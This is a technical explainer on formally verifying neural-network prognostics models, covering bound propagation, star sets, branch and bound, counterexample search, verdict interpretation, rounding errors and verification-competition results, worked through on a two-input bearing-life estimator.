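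Linear bound propagation keeps track of shared inputs by bounding each unit with two linear functions instead of two numbers. Weighted sums are linear already, so they lose no accuracy. Nor do units that are always on or always off. The method has to approximate only the undecided ones. If the sum entering such a unit runs from l, below zero, to u, above zero, then

α·s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u·(s − l) / (u − l)

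for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, which bends below that line.

For h₂, l is −0.10 and u is 0.50, so h₂ is at most (5/6)·(s₂ + 0.1). Putting this into the formula for the estimate gives

y ≤ 100 − 50·(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 25·(5/6)·(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)
 ≈ 152.08 − 29.17·x₁ − 70.83·x₂

Now x₁ appears only once, with its effects through both units added together. Both coefficients are negative, so the expression is largest when both readings are at their lower limits, where it equals 101.25 hours. This exceeds the true maximum by 1.25 hours, down from 7.5.

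The lower bound depends on the slope. With α = 0 it is 65 hours, the same as for intervals, and with α = 1 it is 70, which is exact. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad choice can loosen the bound but can't produce a false proof. In a network with thousands of undecided units, the best slopes are hard to find. CROWN sets them by a simple rule, and α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting each slope to tighten the bound. Both are components of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that Ladner and colleagues describe as combining linear bounds, run on graphics processors, with the branching explained below.

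In a deeper network, the program usually works backwards. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each undecided ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. It needs l and u for each undecided unit to draw these lines, so it has to bound the earlier layers first. Ducoffe compares this with a forward version, which carries the linear functions from the inputs to the output. The forward version needs no bounds in advance and takes about as much computation as running the network, but it is less accurate. A backward pass takes, at best, about as much computation as calculating a gradient, and it becomes slow when there are many outputs. The backward version suits an RUL estimator well because the estimator has only one output.

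In the example, the upper bound of 101.25 still misses the limit of 101 by a quarter of an hour.

### Star sets

A star set describes a whole region of inputs or outputs at once. In the definition that Pal and colleagues use, it consists of a centre c, some basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and a condition P on the coefficients:

{ x : x = c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, and P(a₁, …, aₘ) holds }

P is a list of linear inequalities. In the example, the centre is the test point (0.8, 0.6), the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and P limits a₁ and a₂ to between −0.15 and 0.15. The coefficients are the disturbances in the two readings.

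To pass a star through a weighted sum Wx + b, the program computes Wc + b for the new centre and Wvᵢ for each new vector. It leaves P unchanged. The step is exact. In the example, the centre moves to (0.4, 0.2) and the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that

s₁ = 0.4 + a₁ + a₂
s₂ = 0.2 + a₁ − a₂

Both sums still refer to the same a₁ and a₂, so the star retains the connection that the intervals lost.

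An undecided ReLU bends the region, so a single star can't represent it exactly. The exact method splits the star in two where s₂ is zero. One part gets the extra condition 0.2 + a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0 and passes through unchanged. The other gets the opposite condition, and the program sets its second coordinate to zero. The first part gives estimates from 70 to 100 hours and the second from 75 to 85. Together they give the exact reachable range, which proves the 16-hour property.

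Exact analysis takes a lot of computation because every undecided unit can double the number of stars, although the verifier can discard any empty parts. The verifier also has to identify the undecided units, which may take two linear programs per unit. Each linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear conditions. Solvers handle one quickly, but a convolutional network can require a great many.

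The approximate treatment keeps one star and introduces a new coefficient a₃ for the output of the undecided unit, with three conditions:

a₃ ≥ 0
a₃ ≥ s₂
a₃ ≤ (5/6)·(s₂ + 0.1)

Three linear constraints enclose the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. The estimate then ranges from 70 to 101.25 hours, the same as with the best linear bounds. The verifier doesn't have to choose a slope because the constraints include both lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1. There is still only one star, but each undecided unit adds coefficients.

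A zonotope is a star whose coefficients each have a fixed range and no other conditions. Its extremes can be computed by adding up absolute values, without a linear program. It cannot represent the triangle, so the usual construction encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram, which loosens the lower bound in the example from 70 hours to about 69.2. PyRAT and the Technical University of Munich's verifier CORA both rely on zonotopes. NNV, the star-set tool from Vanderbilt University that Pal and colleagues extended to time series, can use them to speed up its approximate analysis.

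### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In the example, the only approximation concerns h₂, so there are two cases:

h₂ on: y = 150 − 25·x₁ − 75·x₂, at most 100
h₂ off: y = 150 − 50·x₁ − 50·x₂, at most 95

Both maxima are below 101, and the linear bounds have already shown that the estimate can't drop below 70, so the proof is complete after one split. In a larger network, each case usually has other undecided units, and the program picks one and splits again. It stops splitting a case as soon as the bounds prove that the limit holds there. A case with no undecided units is linear, so a solver can settle it exactly.

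The off case applies only where x₁ is at most x₂. If the program ignores that condition and minimises over the whole box, it gets 65 hours, at a point where h₂ is actually on. The error does no harm here because the earlier pass already dealt with the lower limit, but in general such errors leave cases undecided. A linear program can include the condition, but it takes more computation. β-CROWN instead adds β·(x₁ − x₂) to the expression, with β at least zero. This term is never positive in the off case, so the minimum of the new expression over the whole box is still a valid lower bound. With β = 50, the expression becomes 150 − 100·x₂, and its minimum is 75, the exact answer. The calculation is still a simple minimisation over a box, which graphics processors can do for thousands of cases at once.

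A verifier can also hand the branching to a general-purpose solver. Cheng and colleagues write each undecided ReLU as a set of inequalities with a variable b that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ s
h ≤ s + (1 − b)·M
h ≤ b·M

When b is 1, these force h to equal s, and when b is 0, they force h to be zero. M is a constant no smaller than the largest absolute value s can take. The description is exact, but solvers begin by letting b be a fraction, and a larger M then loosens the first upper bound. In the example, that bound is 103.75 hours with M = 0.5 and 222.5 hours with M = 10. The solver reaches 100 either way once it branches on b, but in a large network loose first bounds would leave it with far more cases to explore. Cheng and colleagues therefore run interval propagation first, to find a small M and to remove b from every unit whose sign is known. With this and other improvements to the encoding,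 the solver ran about a hundred times faster on their test networks.

The program can also branch by splitting the input ranges. It can prove the 16-hour property with intervals alone if it divides each reading's range into eight parts, making 64 small boxes. Like partitioning the whole domain, this is practical only with few inputs, so PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks.

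A network's total size is a poor predictor of branching time, because only undecided units cause splits. Relusplitter, a program for making test problems, converts a network into one that gives the same outputs but has more undecided units, which makes it harder to verify. Larger perturbations also tend to leave more units undecided, which is one reason they take longer to analyse. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per property, failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties for a set of image classifiers trained specifically to be easier to verify.

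### The complexity of exact verification

In the 2017 paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Given the on or off state of every unit, a single linear program can quickly confirm that some permitted input produces those states and breaks the property. The difficulty is finding the right combination of states.

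The other half of NP-completeness is that a general, fast verifier could also solve every other problem in the class NP. To show this, one translates a known NP-complete problem into a question about a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Write true as 1 and false as 0. The unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

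is then 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. An output equal to 1 minus the sum of these units reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

A network also accepts fractions, so the translation has to exclude inputs such as 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A second output can sum this expression over all the variables, and the property can require the sum to be zero. The formula has a solution exactly when some input brings the first output to 1 and the second to 0.

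The verification competition includes a benchmark of this kind, SAT ReLU, with 100 formulas of up to 100 variables. Its designer knew every answer in advance, so it can expose wrong verdicts. In 2026 four tools solved all 100.

As that result illustrates, NP-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases, so a particular bearing model may still be quick to verify. The theorem implies that no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every ReLU network and property unless P equals NP, which remains an open question. It doesn't prove that even the hardest cases require exponential time.

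### Searching for a counterexample

The simplest search draws random inputs from the permitted box and runs the network on each. If the allowed deviation in the example is 14 hours, the property is false, but the estimate breaks the limit only in two small triangles at opposite corners of the box. Together the triangles cover about 1/169 of the box's area. A hundred random inputs will miss both triangles 55% of the time, and a thousand will miss them about 0.3% of the time.

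Random sampling becomes much less likely to find a violation as the number of inputs grows. If an estimate depended equally and linearly on 120 inputs, and the limit were again 14/15 of the largest possible deviation, the violating corners would take up less than 10⁻¹²⁶ of the box. Random sampling would almost certainly miss them, although anyone who knew the direction of the effect could find the worst window immediately.

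To choose which way to move each input, the search uses gradients with respect to the inputs to increase the violation, much as training uses gradients with respect to the weights to reduce the error. At the test point, the estimate falls at a rate of 25 hours per unit increase in x₁ and 75 hours per unit increase in x₂, so the search should reduce both readings to raise the estimate. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input by the full δ in the favourable direction in a single step, which here reaches (0.65, 0.45) and the true maximum of 100 hours. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and moves any input that leaves the box back to the box's edge.

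Ducoffe notes that both methods work for regression networks. Many stronger attacks expect a classifier, so Ducoffe converts the requirement into a choice among three scores:

s₀ = min( y − y_min, y_max − y )
s₁ = y_min − y
s₂ = y − y_max

Here y_min and y_max are the allowed limits. The score s₀ is highest when the estimate is between them, s₁ when it is below y_min, and s₂ when it is above y_max. An attack designed to change a classifier's answer will then search for an input that moves the estimate outside these limits.

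Gradients can also lead a search away from the largest change in output. The one-input bearing network from the first section has a narrow spike between 0.50 and 0.52 on an otherwise falling line. At a reading of 0.49, the line slopes down to the right, so a gradient search with δ = 0.02 moves left to 0.47 and raises the estimate by only 1.6 hours. The spike's peak, 28.4 hours above the starting estimate, is at the other end of the interval. Restarting from random points helps because a quarter of the interval lies on the side of the spike, and a search that starts there with small steps will climb to the peak. Ten random starts would still all miss it about 6% of the time.

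SoundnessBench, another set of competition problems, tests this weakness with counterexamples designed to evade PGD. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that tries PGD and then linear bounds without branching, found none of them in 2026, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, searches for counterexamples without using gradients. It spreads sample points evenly through the input box, keeps the regions with the most extreme outputs and runs an optimiser from there. It sometimes reports that a property holds because its search found nothing close to a violation. Its developer describes such reports as high-confidence but unsound.

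### Proving first or searching first

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues developed a two-step method to verify Collins's bearing estimator. The first step is abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values and includes the interval, zonotope and star methods above. The second step, simulation-based falsification, runs the network on concrete inputs to look for counterexamples to the properties that the first step could not prove. The team combined the two to settle more properties and handle larger problems.

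The example shows what each step can contribute if the first one uses linear bounds:

| Allowed deviation | Bounds (70 to 101.25 hours) | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | Proof | Not needed |
| 16 hours | No proof | Finds nothing, because the property is true |
| 14 hours | No proof | Counterexample at (0.65, 0.45) |

At 16 hours, neither bounding the output nor searching for counterexamples can settle the question. No counterexample exists, so more sampling would not help, and the verifier must tighten the bounds or split the input region.

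NNV reverses this order. In the competition entries reproduced by Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al., it first runs a fixed number of simulations. If they produce no counterexample, it computes a coarse over-approximation, then a finer one, and where possible an exact analysis, until it has a proof or runs out of time. At 16 hours, the simulations would find nothing, the approximate star would reach 101.25, and the exact stars would complete the proof. This final exact stage is the important difference from the two-step method.

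Between a bounding step and a search, the order affects only the running time, unless a time limit cuts one of them short. Let A be the cost of an unsuccessful search, B the cost of bounding, and p the share of properties that are false. Searching first wastes A on every true property, and bounding first wastes B on every false one. If the search finds every violation and the bounds prove everything else, searching first is quicker when

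A / B < p / (1 − p)

In the 2026 competition, 17 of the 62 properties for the Collins networks were false. Searching for counterexamples before computing bounds would save time on that set if an unsuccessful search took less than about 38% as long as bounding. Engineers don't know in advance how likely a property is to be false, but they can usually expect more violations when the perturbation is large or the allowed deviation is small, so a quick search is a sensible start in those cases. For a network that has already passed similar tests, it may be better to start with the bounds.

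Ducoffe describes an Airbus pipeline for a network that estimates stresses in aircraft structures. It also starts by searching for counterexamples, using PGD, then computes bounds with CROWN and sends the remaining cases to an exact solver. PGD found every violation in that study, so the exact solver only had to prove the cases that CROWN could not.

### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

Linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors, is currently the strongest general approach. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of unit states is impossible, it records that combination and avoids it in other branches.

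α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. In second place, with 2,279, was a newcomer called Vibecheck, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. The Stony Brook University team behind Vibecheck built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, stars and a general-purpose solver with its own branch-and-bound program for graphics processors.

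A benchmark of small text classifiers gives a rough idea of how much branching helps. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both found all 662 counterexamples, but SuperSimple, which does not branch, proved 161 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 418. Gradient search was enough to disprove the false properties in this benchmark, but proving most of the true ones took more than a single pass of linear bounds.

The ranking is less informative for prognostic models, because the Collins networks are fairly easy by current standards. Seven tools solved all 62 of their properties in 2026, including nnenum, a star-set verifier that ran without a graphics processor and came eleventh overall. An engineer with a model of similar size can probably choose a tool for its licence or its support for the property format, but the tool needs to both prove properties and search for counterexamples. On the same 62 properties,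 CORA proved all 45 true ones but found no counterexamples, while SobolBox found counterexamples to all 17 false ones but reported only one of the true ones as holding.

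## Sorting results into valid, invalid and unknown

A property is classed as valid if the tool has proved that no input in the perturbed set violates it, invalid if a known input in the set violates it, and unknown if the tool has established neither.

### The evidence for each verdict

A result is valid only if the tool proves the property for the whole perturbed set. If the tool divides the set into 64 boxes and proves the property in 63 of them, the result is still unknown, because the last box could contain a violation.

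Checking a deviation limit takes two queries, one for estimates that are too high and one for estimates that are too low. The limit is valid only if the tool rules out both, and a counterexample of either kind makes it invalid. In the two-input example of the previous section, the estimate was 85 hours and the allowed deviation 16. Linear bounds of 70 to 101.25 hours ruled out an estimate of 69 or less but not one of 101 or more. The verdict at that stage was unknown because an overestimate, the more dangerous error, was still possible. Recording the two queries separately is therefore worthwhile.

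An invalid verdict needs a counterexample that also violates the property on the deployed network. The engineer checks that the input lies inside the perturbed set, then runs it on the software and hardware used in service. This second check is needed because the verifier uses its own copy of the network, often converted from another file format, and may calculate with a different precision. If the verifier calculated 70.01 hours for an input but the deployed network returns 69.99, that input does not exceed a limit of 70 hours. The verdict then returns to unknown, because other inputs in the set might still exceed the limit.

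Bounds alone can occasionally refute a property. When the calculated range lies entirely outside the limits, every permitted input is a counterexample. MathWorks gives the example of a tester who supplies the wrong class label for a classifier. Bounds can't refute a limit on deviation if the tool treats the perturbed set as one piece, because the set contains the recorded window, whose deviation is zero. A tool that only computes bounds can then return valid or unknown, but never invalid.

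### What different tools call the verdicts

Tools and papers use different words for the three verdicts. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), on the difference between verified and deployed networks, uses "true", "false" and "unknown". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests verifiers for general software and splits their inconclusive results by cause.

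| Where the result appears | Valid | Invalid | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification competition | holds, unsat, verified | violated, sat, falsified | unknown, timeout, error |
| MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness* | verified | violated | unproven |
| *No Soundness in the Real World* | true | false | unknown |
| *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* | true | false | timeout, out of memory, unknown, error |

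"Sat" means the property fails, because the property file describes a counterexample and the tool has found an input that matches that description. A script that counts "sat" as a pass would report failures as successes.

The word "verified" can also mislead, because the results that Ladner and colleagues published for 2026 use it in two ways. The tables for single benchmarks use it only for proofs, while the table of "instances verified" also counts counterexamples. Of the 3,164 instances it lists for the winner, α,β-CROWN, 1,182 are counterexamples.

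### Why a verifier returns "unknown"

The property may be true but the bounds too loose to prove it, as with the 101.25 hours above. MathWorks shows the same effect in one of its collision-avoidance networks. When the speeds of the two aircraft vary by 3%, the CROWN method proves that the advice stays the same. At 8% it returns "unproven", although the advice still does not change.

The tool may also run out of time or memory. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the software verifier ESBMC settled 162 of 912 tasks, timed out on 539 and ran out of memory on the other 211. How often this happens depends on the network as well as the tool. Ladner and colleagues report timeout rates from 1.3% to 14.3% for the image classifiers in the previous section on which α,β-CROWN sometimes ran out of time.

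Some tools can't analyse certain networks at all. The function in MathWorks' documentation accepts standard rescaling of the inputs but not custom rescaling functions. SobolBox, the sampling tool from the previous section, returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 inputs. This kind of unknown carries no information about the network, so it should be easy to distinguish from other unknowns in the log.

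Finally, the property may be false, but the search missed the violation. When MathWorks widened the variation in speed to 25%, even the tighter α-CROWN bounds left every alternative piece of advice "unproven". A search from random starting points then found a counterexample on its eighth attempt, so the verdict would have remained unknown if the search had stopped after seven.

A missed violation and a loose bound both produce the verdict "unknown", but comparing the largest deviation the search has found with the largest the bounds allow helps to tell them apart. In the two-input example, these are 15 and 16.25 hours. Only limits between the two numbers remain unknown, so an engineer who could accept 17 hours already has a proof. If the numbers were 15 and 60, the engineer would know very little about the worst case.

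### Reducing the number of unknowns

The usual order is to tighten the bounds, split the input set, run a complete solver and then search for longer. The steps that need the least computation come first, so fewer properties are left for the more demanding ones.

Changing a setting is often enough to tighten the bounds. For the 8% variation, switching from CROWN to α-CROWN made it possible to prove the property. The extra computation time is usually manageable. In another MathWorks example, α-CROWN took 257 seconds for 500 images.

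Splitting the input set also proved the 8% case, this time with plain CROWN. MathWorks split the range of the other aircraft's speed at 1,050 feet per second, and the tool verified both parts. With 120 inputs, it makes sense to split the ranges of only the few that most affect the estimate, such as the newest readings of one indicator.

A complete solver can settle the remaining cases if it supports that type of network and the time limit is long enough. If it runs out of time, a longer search from new starting points may still find a violation. This search usually comes last because it can only refute a property.

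None of this helps with an unsupported layer. The engineer can try another tool or rewrite the network in an equivalent form. For instance, if a custom function rescales an input x by subtracting m and dividing by s, the first layer can absorb it:

w·(x − m)/s + b = (w/s)·x + (b − w·m/s)

The weight w becomes w/s and the constant b becomes b − w·m/s. The rewritten network should then give the same estimates as the original on the test windows, apart from rounding.

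The counterexample at 25% also shows why someone should look at each violation. The other aircraft was flying much more slowly than in the original encounter, and the network advised that there was no conflict, which MathWorks considers sensible. The property was false, so "invalid" was the correct verdict, but the fault lay in the requirement, which covered too wide a range of speeds.

### Counting the unknowns

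Suppose a team tests 100 properties and gets 60 valid, 10 invalid and 30 unknown. At least 10 of them are false, and at most 40 are, so the true failure rate is between 10% and 40%. In general, with N properties, I of them invalid and U unknown,

I / N ≤ failure rate ≤ (I + U) / N

Counting the unknowns as valid gives 10%, which is correct only if all 30 are true. Dropping them from the denominator gives 10/70, or about 14%. That figure would be fair if the undecided properties failed as often as the decided ones, but there is no reason to expect this, because verifiers tend to settle the easy cases and leave undecided those where the model's estimate comes close to its limit.

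Dropping the unknowns also makes a weak tool look good. In one MathWorks example, the function tested 500 images of handwritten digits with a perturbation of 0.1 per pixel. It verified 38, found no violations and left 462 unproven. Dropping the unknowns would give the network a perfect record, even though its failure rate could be anything from 0% to 92.4%. Another run, which used α-CROWN and a perturbation a tenth as large, verified 493 images, found 2 violations and left 5 unproven, so the failure rate was between 0.4% and 1.4%.

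Researchers who train robust image classifiers already use a conservative measure, "certified accuracy", which counts only images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Ladner and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 60.3% for the classifier with the 14.3% timeout rate. If every image that timed out were robust, the figure would be 74.6%.

The decision determines which end of the range matters. The 10 known failures may be enough to send a bearing model back for retraining, but a claim that the model is safe has to allow for as many as 40 failures. The team should also check where the unknowns fall, since 30 undecided properties near the end of a bearing's life are more worrying than 30 on new bearings. The percentage describes only the tested properties and doesn't directly measure how many estimates will be wrong in service.

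### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A neural network adds up thousands of products. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations across different machines, notes that the order of additions can vary with the hardware, the software and even the scheduling of one run.

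The differences are tiny, but they can decide a verdict when the estimate is very close to the limit. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the property on one machine and not on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier years. They therefore scored the tools twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly when they ran it again, and the second allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The number of incorrect results in the main track changed a great deal:

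| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The tolerance raises the error count because more counterexamples qualify, and each one can contradict another tool's report that the property holds. On one set of image classifiers, NNV ranked first with zero tolerance, reporting that 190 properties held. Applying the tolerance turned 19 of those results into errors and moved NNV to last place.

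Neither count is entirely right. Zero tolerance can reject a genuine counterexample because of rounding on the organisers' machine, whereas a tolerance slightly changes the property, so a correct proof can be marked wrong. The 2026 rules separate the two problems. Ladner and colleagues require the input to lie exactly within the permitted set and run it in a fixed software environment. Suppose the property forbids estimates of 70 hours or more:

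- If the network returns 70.00002, the counterexample is correct and overturns any claimed proof.
- If it returns 69.99995, which is within 10⁻⁴ of the limit, the tool gets full points but the result can't overturn a proof.
- If it returns 69.999, the counterexample is wrong.

The organisers call this a compromise, since the fixed environment also rounds its results.

Rounding affects proofs as well. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that sound verifiers have been sound only for an ideal, full-precision network, which is the wrong target because nobody deploys that network. MathWorks warns that in rare cases accumulated rounding errors can push a network's output outside the computed bounds, including when the network runs as generated C or C++ code.

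For a bearing model, a small safety margin is probably enough in most cases. If the requirement is 10 hours, the team can prove a bound of 9.99 hours, which leaves 36 seconds for rounding error. Steep parts of the network magnify errors, but even at the spike in the one-input example, where the slope is 2,920 hours per unit, an error of 10⁻⁷ in the reading changes the output by only about 0.0003 hours. The team can check whether the margin is plausible by comparing the deployed and verified versions on the test windows. A guarantee requires a verifier that includes rounding in its bounds, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does on ordinary processors.

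Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding, but general software verifiers do not yet do this well. Without added models of mathematical functions, CBMC correctly settled 371 of the 912 tasks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, more than any other tool, but it also reported 121 violations that did not exist. With one set of added models, it reported 25.

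### Catching unsound tools

The competition's penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer, against 10 for a right one, is meant to discourage guessing. A tool that is right with probability p expects to gain

10p − 150(1 − p)

points per answer, which is positive if p is above 93.75%. NNV's 171 correct and 19 incorrect claims on the image classifiers amount to 90%, so they cost it points. A tool that was right 95% of the time would still profit from claiming proofs it didn't have. That may be acceptable in a competition, but one false proof in twenty would be far too many for an aircraft part.

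The penalty also applies only if a tool supplies a counterexample. Otherwise, a false proof earns full points. Benchmarks with known answers, such as SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench from the previous section, are meant to expose these false proofs.

In 2025, all 50 properties in SoundnessBench were false, yet CORA reported 18 as holding and NeuralSAT 12. Under zero tolerance, both tools earned points for these answers because the scoring relied on submitted counterexamples rather than the known answers. With the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the scoring penalised all 30 answers, so the higher error count was more accurate in this case.

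The 2026 results contain many errors too. Ladner and colleagues count 955 for the new tool Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and even one for α,β-CROWN. These include missing or invalid counterexamples, and Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Replaying every counterexample will catch errors like these, but detecting false proofs requires other checks.

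A quick way to check a proof is to run the network on random permitted inputs and compare the outputs with the verifier's bounds, as the tool ACT does. If the bounds are 70 to 101.25 hours and some input gives 103, the verifier has a bug. This check can expose wrong bounds, but passing it doesn't prove the bounds are correct. A second verifier gives further support if it shares little code with the first. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use the same bounding library, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both.

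### Proofs that another program can check

A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to output its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. In the two-input example, the proof of the upper limit could consist of the formulas for the two cases in the previous section, h₂ on and h₂ off, with their maxima of 100 and 95 hours. Both are below the limit of 101.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, the formulas match the network and the arithmetic is right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the bounds, so a bug in the search can't make a false proof pass. The checker can be short enough for people to inspect, and it can calculate with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

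For a large network, the proof may have many thousands of cases, which take time to write, store and check. Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for producing such proofs in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since worked on generating and checking them. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues both describe making them mandatory for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) reports that the competition for conventional software already uses separate validators to check the evidence that verifiers produce.

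A checked proof applies only to the network and property in the files, so the checker can't detect a mistake in the property, such as input limits on the wrong scale.

### Proofs and statistical claims

Some tools, such as SobolBox, use samples to conclude that a property holds. On a benchmark of text classifiers in 2025, SobolBox's errors rose from 21 to 403 once the scoring allowed a small tolerance, so its "high-confidence" answers should be treated with caution.

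Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a more precise statement. The tool runs the network on n random disturbances and records the largest deviation. If the next disturbance comes from the same distribution, the chance that it produces a larger deviation is at most 1/(n + 1), averaged over the possible samples. If the largest deviation in 999 disturbances is 9.2 hours, the chance that the next disturbance produces a deviation above 9.2 hours is at most one in a thousand. NNV includes a method of this type because such methods scale better to large networks and inputs, although their guarantees are only probabilistic.

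Such a claim can be true even though the property is false. In the 120-input estimate from the previous section, random samples would almost certainly miss the violations. The conformal guarantee would be correct, but the violations would still exist. The guarantee also depends on the choice of distribution. If the tool varies each reading independently and uniformly, it will almost never produce a window in which every reading is at its upper limit, although an amplifier fault could.

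The competition has no separate label for statistical claims, so a sampled result and a sound proof can both appear as "unsat". A team should check which method produced each answer. A property with only statistical support counts as unknown, though the team can report the estimated probability next to it.

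## Enlarging the perturbation: why deviations become more likely

Each verifier run covers one perturbation size δ, but engineers usually want to check several because they rarely know exactly how large the disturbances in service will be. As δ grows, more test points fail, and the number can never fall because the larger set of perturbations contains the smaller one. How fast the number rises depends on the network's weights and on whether the perturbation produces readings unlike any in the training data.

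### A larger perturbation contains every smaller one

Take one recorded window x, and let B(δ) be the set of windows in which every perturbed reading lies within δ of its recorded value. A reading within 0.05 of the record is also within 0.10 of it. In general, if δ ≤ δ′, then

B(δ) ⊆ B(δ′)

A proof at 0.10 also covers 0.05, because the larger set contains every window in the smaller one. For the same reason, a counterexample found at 0.05 is still a counterexample at 0.10. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, call this second case trivial, since it doesn't require running the verifier again.

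*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) treats the inclusion as part of a more general relation called refinement. One question refines another about the same network if it adds no permitted inputs and no forbidden outputs. A proof for an allowed deviation ε of 10 hours therefore also holds for 20 hours, because raising ε only removes forbidden outputs.

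Now let D(δ) be the largest deviation at one test point:

D(δ) = max |f(x′) − f(x)| over all x′ in B(δ)

Increasing δ enlarges the set of allowed inputs, so the maximum deviation D(δ) never falls. A test point fails when D(δ) exceeds ε, so a point that fails at one δ also fails at every larger δ. The share of test points that truly fail therefore never falls as δ grows, but it need not reach 100%. For example, a network that always outputs 500 hours never fails. If the tester keeps every reading inside its valid range, the share also stops rising once the set of allowed inputs fills that range.

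The argument holds only if the network, test points, perturbed inputs and ε stay the same. It doesn't apply if one test perturbs the crest factor and the next perturbs the root mean square. It can also fail when the tester builds the input limits from samples. Longuet and colleagues drew ten new noisy copies at each noise strength, so the limits for stronger noise need not enclose those for weaker noise. For amplitude scaling, they varied the strength from about half the stated value up to the full value, so a 2% test may leave out the small changes that a 1% test includes.

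### One test point at five sizes

In the two-indicator example from the section on verifiers, the recorded readings are 0.8 and 0.6 and the estimate is 85 hours. Let the allowed deviation now be 20 hours, with a change of exactly 20 still acceptable. Interval propagation followed by a search for counterexamples gives these results:

| δ | Range of x₁ | Interval bound on the deviation (hours) | True worst case (hours) | Verdict |
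|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 7.5 | 5 | valid |
| 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 15 | 10 | valid |
| 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 22.5 | 15 | unknown |
| 0.20 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 30 | 20 | unknown |
| 0.25 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 32.5 | 25 | invalid |

At 0.15 and 0.20 the property is true, but the bound is above 20 hours and the search has nothing to find. At 0.25 the search finds the readings (1.05, 0.85), for which the estimate drops to 60 hours. (A property file that counts a change of exactly 20 hours as a violation would make the verdict at 0.20 invalid as well.)

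In the table, only the perturbation size of 0.25 takes x₁ past 1, the upper limit of its valid range, so the failure might come only from out-of-range readings. To check, the engineer can clip the perturbed set to the valid range and run the test again. The worst readings are then (1.00, 0.85), with an estimate of 61.25 hours and a deviation of 23.75 hours. The property still fails, so readings within the valid range can also cause a violation. If ε were 24 hours, the property would hold on the clipped set and fail only for out-of-range readings.

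### Real deviation and loose bounds

The true worst case grows with δ because a larger δ allows readings that move the estimate further. The interval bound grows for the same reason, and also because its over-approximation error rises from 2.5 hours at δ = 0.05 to 10 hours at δ = 0.20.

This error is easy to calculate as long as no ReLU unit can switch. The reading x₁ affects the estimate through h₁ at −50 hours per unit and through h₂ at +25. These effects partly cancel, leaving −25, but interval propagation adds their absolute values and gives 75. For x₂ the effects are −50 and −25, which don't cancel, so both methods give 75. The bound therefore grows at 150 hours per unit of δ, and the true deviation at 100. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, derive the same kind of ratio for networks that process long sequences. For very small perturbations,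 the looseness of interval bounds approaches the sum of the absolute effects along every path divided by the true sensitivity. Here this ratio is 1.5.

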